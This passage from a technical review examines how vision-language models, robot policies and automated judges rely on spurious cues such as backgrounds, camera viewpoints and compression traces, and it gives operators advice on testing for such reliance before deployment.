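But the photographs of men and women also differ in ways other than the person's gender. Hirota and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from one type of information at a time, using equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Accuracy was 71% to 81% from a list of the objects in the photograph, 58% to 66% from the background, and 56% to 68% from coarse colour patterns. Accuracy from lighting was close to chance in three of the four collections. If a model answers "yes" because of a tennis racket, and more of the men are holding rackets, the test will show a gender gap.

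To test how much this matters, the researchers changed the photographs slightly and measured the gap again. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's gap by 20% on average. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one collection. Changes in colour had a moderate effect, and most changes in lighting shifted the gap by less than 10%. In a human study, the edits did not affect whether people could recognise the person's gender.

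The percentages may exaggerate the effect because they are relative to the original gap, and the researchers excluded only gaps below half a percentage point. A shift of less than one point could change a gap just above that limit by 166%. Black boxes and blur may also disturb a model's answers in ways unrelated to gender, and black boxes are a harsher edit than a change in brightness. The classifiers give firm evidence that the photographs contain confounding cues, but how much those cues affect bias scores is less certain.

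Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing this sensitivity alongside each bias score, because they doubt that anyone can build a collection free of such cues. This would help diagnose the gap, but if a model gives worse answers about women because of the objects around them, the women in the photographs are still worse off. Training the model to ignore gender might not help them.

### From scores to claims

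The least demanding claim is that a cue affects a model's answers. Causal-HalBench, SpurLens and VLMBias's pictures with the subject hidden all support it for at least some models and cues, because they change or compare the cue and record how the answers change. CounterAnimal supports it for CLIP, mainly through the later experiment with animals on plain grey. SpuriVerse's paired generated pictures provide some support for each of its correlations, but only for the three models that helped select them. MM-SpuBench's scores cannot establish the claim on their own. A search by frequency cannot establish it either. *SPELUNKA* finds associations nobody anticipated, but it does not assess whether they do harm, and its results require human judgement.

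To measure the size of an effect, a benchmark should ideally change only the cue and include a control edit to show how much the editing itself matters. The lesion-erasure study comes closest. Without such a control, estimates depend heavily on the method. Cutting the animals out of their backgrounds in CounterAnimal shrank the accuracy gap by 6.5 points. When Rubinstein and colleagues instead kept the background and gave the animal's outline as an extra input to AlphaCLIP, a modified CLIP, the gap shrank by only 1.8 points.

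A benchmark can rank models only if it gives them all the same pictures and cues, and if none of the ranked models influenced the selection. SpurLens fails the first condition because Hosseini and colleagues chose a separate cue for each model. SpuriVerse's original photographs put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, while MM-SpuBench may have favoured GPT-4V, which wrote the questions. VLMBias can rank models on its own questions if they all get the same prompts, but the ranking will partly reflect how well the models count.

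MVI-Bench meets more of these conditions for large models, but their ranking still depends on the measure. GPT-5 Chat was more accurate than GPT-4.1 on both the normal pictures (83% against just under 80%) and the misleading ones (63.8% against 62.8%). Its sensitivity was worse (23.0% against 20.8%) because it started with higher accuracy on the normal pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published sensitivity of 22.0% would put it between the two, but its category scores imply about 26%. The 22.0 seems to be the drop in percentage points, entered in the wrong column.

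## What reliance on cues means for deployed systems

It often makes sense for a model to use a street to help recognise a hydrant. When the view is poor, ignoring the setting would lead to more mistakes. Relying on the setting becomes a problem when the model receives pictures in which setting and object no longer go together as they did in training.

Suppose a model can make out only a blurred red shape, which is ten times as likely to appear in a picture with a hydrant as in one without. In training, 20% of street pictures and 1% of indoor pictures contained a hydrant. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by ten:

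street: 20/80 × 10 = 2.5, a probability of 71%

indoors: 1/99 × 10 ≈ 0.10, a probability of 9%

The best answers are therefore "yes" in the street and "no" indoors. If half of all pictures show streets, these answers are right for 77% of the pictures with such a shape. A model that ignored the setting would do best by always answering "yes", and would be right 54% of the time.

Now suppose a city keeps most of its hydrants underground, so only 1% of its street pictures show one. The probability of a hydrant behind the red shape drops to 9%, but the model still answers "yes", as it learned to do. It is wrong about 91% of the street pictures with such a shape.

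When an object is clearly visible, the setting should be almost irrelevant. If the visual evidence is 10,000 times as likely with a hydrant as without one, the probability that a hydrant is present is at least 99% at either base rate. A model that misses a clearly visible hydrant in a warehouse either extracts less information from the picture than a person does or gives the setting too much weight.

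### From measured gaps to error rates

The harm from a cue depends on how often it appears in the pictures a system receives. If q is the share of the object's pictures that contain the cue, then

accuracy = q × (accuracy with cue) + (1 − q) × (accuracy without cue)

With the COCO averages from Hosseini and colleagues (88.0% with the cue and 67.6% without it for GPT-4o-mini, 96.9% and 86.4% for Qwen3.5-9B), the formula gives these accuracies for different mixes of pictures, in percent:

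| Share of pictures with the cue | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0 | 95.9 |
| 50% | 77.8 | 91.7 |
| 20% | 71.7 | 88.5 |

From the first row to the last, the share of objects that GPT-4o-mini misses doubles from 14% to 28%. The share that Qwen3.5-9B misses rises by about half as many percentage points, but it nearly triples, from about 4% to 11.5%.

These averages are for the strongest cue SpurLens found for each type of object, and choosing the largest gap inflates them. If GPT-4o-mini's true gap were 9.8 points, the low end of the range estimated earlier, the same change in pictures would lower accuracy by 7 points instead of 14.

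False alarms matter most when the object is rare. Suppose a system checks 10,000 pictures and 1% of them contain the object. With the strongest cue in every picture, GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate of 11.2% would produce about 1,109 false alarms among the 9,900 pictures without the object. The model would also find 88 of the 100 objects, so only about 7% of its "yes" answers would be right. Without the cue, its hallucination rate of 1.4% would produce about 139 false alarms, and the model would find 68 of the objects, so about a third of its "yes" answers would be right.

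A typical cue would cause fewer false alarms. GPT-4o-mini's 2.6% rate for pictures from the object's broad category would produce about 257, and its 0.5% rate for pictures from other categories would produce about 50.

### Why these errors are easy to overlook

When a model relies on a cue, its errors are concentrated in the pictures where the cue is misleading. If a fifth of the 9,900 pictures without the object contain the strongest cue, they produce about 222 false alarms, while the other four fifths produce 111. The false alarm rate is then about 11% with the cue and 1.4% without it, but 3.4% overall. Someone who checks 100 random pictures would find three or four false alarms and probably no pattern, but a site where the cue is always present would have more than three times the overall rate.

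A model's confidence may not reveal its reliance on cues. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that the question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next word changed. Across six models and three benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed for between 40% and 97% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. In six published examples, three models gave wrong answers with over 99% confidence, and the blur hardly changed their probabilities.

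But a weak reaction to the blur doesn't always indicate an error. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth of POPE where it reacted least, and none in the fifth where it reacted most. On MMVP, another test of perception, the pattern reversed, with an error rate of 15% where it reacted least and 25% where it reacted most.

#### Do different models fail together?

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models from eight families on three sets of visual questions. On one set, VQAv2, the correlation between two models' scores on individual questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. A weighted vote of all 17 on VQAv2 was only 0.4 points more accurate than the best single model.

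Models may make the same errors for reasons other than shared cues, since a blurred picture or an ambiguous question is hard for every model. The sample also included five versions of Qwen2.5-VL, whose similarity could have increased the overlap in errors. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations between different architectures on MMMU's college-level questions, so the overlap seems to depend on the task.

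*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two models both missed 32% to 37% of the A-OKVQA questions that at least one of them missed. Two models that each made independent errors on 20% of questions would have an overlap of 11%. GPT-5 sorted the shared errors by type and assigned both models' errors to the same type in 71% to 76% of cases. This agreement is closer to evidence of common weaknesses, although using a few broad types would also produce high agreement.

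Text models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing one strong model with another may therefore provide less protection against these mistakes than it seems to.

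Systems that use the same encoder can share its weaknesses. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) searched for sentences that CLIP's text encoder failed to distinguish, such as descriptions of a shelf with "a few" or "many" books. These sentences also caused errors in image and video generators, including Midjourney 5.1 and DALL-E. This is direct evidence of shared failure, but only for the text encoder and systems that generate images or video.

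For models that answer questions about pictures, the vision encoder is probably only part of the explanation. Zhang's six models used several different encoders, yet blur tended to leave their answers unchanged on the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.51 between models in the same family and 0.37 between models in different families. Simple classifiers could detect blur from each encoder's output with 72% to 79% accuracy, even for questions where the blur rarely changed the answer. Detecting blur is easier than recognising what it hides, so this doesn't prove that the encoder had captured the relevant detail.

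Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested whether models had encoded the detail itself, such as an object's colour or material. They estimate that 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's occurred even though the model had encoded the necessary evidence. Their cautious lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. Choosing two models with different encoders therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

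### Driving questions without a view of the road

A medical model can use a chest drain as a cue for the disease it treats, and a driving model may use cues in the question. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions about road scenes, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* They tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on normal pictures, pictures damaged in 15 different ways and completely black pictures. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a vehicle or pedestrian is moving, where guessing would score about 33%.

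| Model | Normal picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

For the first four models, the picture added almost nothing to average accuracy. The questions name the camera and the object's position in its picture, which can be enough for a reasonable guess. Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy fell far more without the picture, but it may have declined to guess more often. With the picture, it was hardly more accurate than GPT-4o. People scored 93.3% with normal pictures.

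A model can also earn a high average score by favouring the most common answer. In DriveLM, the dataset from which Xie and colleagues took the questions for DriveBench, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour. A model could therefore score 78.6% on these questions without detecting a single turn. After Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, GPT-4o scored 25.5% on such questions, about the same as guessing.

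The questions are about single stored frames, and some are hard to answer without the frames before and after. The results don't measure how safely a car would drive, but they show that a model can give a plausible explanation of a driving decision that doesn't depend on the road shown. Several models answered more often that they could not tell when the question mentioned the damage to the picture, but they seldom did so otherwise.

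### Robots that follow the camera angle

A robot policy turns camera images and an instruction into movements, so a shortcut can make it perform the wrong task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose policy, on two tasks with a real robot arm. They filmed one task only from viewpoint A and the other only from viewpoint B. When they later gave the instruction for the second task with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot often performed the first task. It succeeded in only 20% of trials with swapped viewpoints.

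Xing and colleagues broke the link between viewpoint and task in two ways. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success on the swapped pairings to 75%. Generating artificial views of the original demonstrations raised it to 55%. The experiment covers one robot arm and a handful of tasks, but the researchers controlled the pairing, so the cause is clearer than in most tests with photographs.

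They also worked out how strongly a task u and an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, become linked when a dataset combines two equally large collections. If the collections have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and u and v are independent within each, the normalised mutual information is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of four entropies, in bits: those of the tasks and of the viewpoints in each collection. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the measure falls to one third.

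Variety in training data helps only if it is independent of the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller policy, fell to zero on new pairings of task and viewpoint. The same problem can arise when developers combine data from many laboratories. Three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings, were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

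### Models that judge other models' answers

Developers also use multimodal models to grade answers about pictures, for evaluation and for training rewards. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked these models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with people's. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on one benchmark and less than 5 on another. GPT-4o, for instance, agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it.

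The judges relied heavily on how informative an answer seemed. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o was 59.0 points more accurate when people preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one. Detail is partly a legitimate criterion, because standard judging instructions ask for it. It becomes misleading when the extra detail is false, as when an answer names a park that the picture doesn't identify.

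Zou and colleagues measured the effect of changing the base rates. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the original cases, and the stronger judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the share of such cases was raised to 50%, their accuracy fell to around 55%, just above guessing. GPT-4o's figures imply about 85% accuracy when the more informative answer is better and 26% when it is worse, which average to 56% when the two kinds of case are equally common.

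Asking the judge to correct the candidate answers against the picture before comparing them raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. Much of the problem lay in how the judges weighed the answers, since they could often answer the original question correctly themselves.

An explanation can mislead a judge too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on the same answers with and without supporting explanations. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown without an explanation but only 29.7% of those shown with a plain one. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, so tracking accuracy alone would miss most of the change.

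Vague explanations that did not support the particular answer made judges slightly more likely to reject it, so the leniency did not come simply from the presence of an explanation. Plausible explanations made some judges more lenient, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they came with plausible explanations. Telling judges to decide conservatively helped on average, but not for every model.

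An automated judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues used text models to grade one another and found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A developer who tests for shortcuts with an automated judge should therefore check a sample of its verdicts by hand, particularly those on wrong answers.

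### Invisible traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible to people, such as the faint patterns that cameras and image-processing software leave in the pixels. Vision encoders capture these patterns well enough for a simple classifier to predict the camera model or JPEG compression with better-than-chance accuracy. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue that encoders learn the patterns because the patterns are correlated with what the picture shows. Among captioned web images, for example, photos of football tend to come from longer lenses than photos of plots of land.

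In one experiment, researchers recompressed ImageNet's training pictures so that each class tended to have its own JPEG settings, then trained encoders on them. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, the encoders became more sensitive to compression and eventually less accurate on ordinary pictures. The encoders also became better at detecting resizing and the make of the camera, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

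A second experiment used CLIP's training method on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures. Camera settings interfered most with recognition when they were most strongly linked to topics in the training set. The natural link between compression and class in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the artificial experiments exaggerate the usual effect.

Randomly blurring pictures, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale during training made the encoder less sensitive to the traces left by cameras and compression. It also raised one model's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues tested encoders rather than complete multimodal language models, and they leave open how much the traces affect later tasks. Still, an operator who changes cameras or compression settings has reason to test the system again, even if the new pictures look the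 same.

### Testing a system before use

An operator can begin by listing possible cues, such as backgrounds, accompanying objects, camera positions, text in the picture and the wording of the question. People who know the workplace will think of some, and a language model can suggest more, as in SpurLens. Both sources will miss associations that seem odd.

#### Finding cues nobody thought of

*SPELUNKA* looks for such associations by comparing the pictures a model ranks highest with the rest of a collection. It works as follows:

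1. A captioning model describes every picture, say in a collection of faces.
2. A language model extracts objects, descriptions and settings from the captions, and a clustering program merges terms with the same meaning.
3. The encoder under test ranks the pictures by how well they match a query such as "person".
4. For each term e, the program computes Δ(e) = p_top(e) − p_all(e), the difference between its frequency in the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection.
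5. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples and keeps the terms whose difference is reliably above or below zero.

For the query "person", an encoder called AIMv2 favoured Asian women by 18.7 percentage points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling faces by 12.3, although none of these attributes is relevant to whether someone is a person. When the researchers repeated the search on a second collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare across several encoders had the same direction as in the first.

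The captioning model can have biases of its own. If it mentions a feature in a share α of the pictures that have it and a share β of those that don't, the expected result is

Δ_observed = (α − β) × Δ_true

If the captioner mentions a smile for 60% of smiling faces and 10% of others, a true excess of 20 points would appear as 10 points, still in the right direction. This holds only if the captioner is equally reliable for top-ranked pictures and the rest. If smiles are easier to recognise in the top-ranked pictures, the captions could show an excess that doesn't exist.

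The method also finds associations that are not spurious. For example, a search for "jewelry" may favour rings, which are jewelry. Its experiments used encoders that rank pictures, so an operator would have to test an association further before assuming that it affects a chat model's answers.

#### Comparing matched cases

For each suspected cue, the operator needs pictures of all four combinations of object and cue, as in SpurLens. The pictures should come from the system's own cameras and match as closely as possible in lighting, distance and object size. Edited pictures also need control edits, as in the lesion-erasure study.

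Groups of 100 pictures are often too small to compare reliably. At an accuracy of about 88%, using 400 pictures in each group halves the margin of error on the difference between two groups, from about 9 points to 4.5. Measuring rare false alarms takes even more pictures, since a rate of 1.4% produces only one or two in a hundred.

#### Removing the evidence

The operator should repeat the test questions with no picture, with a black picture, and with a picture from another case. If accuracy barely changes, the operator needs different questions to test whether the system uses the pictures.

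Zhang's blur test is more specific because it blurs only the region where a detector finds the object named in the question. An operator with access to the model's probabilities can measure the full change in them. Without that access, the operator can count changed answers, which is a rougher measure. An unchanged answer may mean that the model relied on a spurious cue, but the rest of the picture may also contain enough legitimate evidence, so the case is worth inspecting.

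#### Reporting the worst group

The report should give the accuracy, false alarms and number of pictures for each group. An operator can then weight the groups by how often they occur at a new site, as in the calculation for GPT-4o-mini, instead of assuming the old average will hold.

The lowest group score also needs checking, because it can be low by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 88% on each of 20 groups, and each group were tested with 50 pictures, the lowest score would still be about 79% by chance. Testing the lowest-scoring group again on new pictures shows whether the model has a real weakness there.

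If the weakness is real, training the model to ignore the cue may not be the best remedy, since SpuriVerse's most effective fine-tuning lowered scores on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. If the operator can recognise the risky setting in advance, sending those pictures to a person avoids that loss. Otherwise, the operator can collect training examples that break the link, as Xing and colleagues did with the third object, and repeat the full test on both unusual and ordinary pictures.
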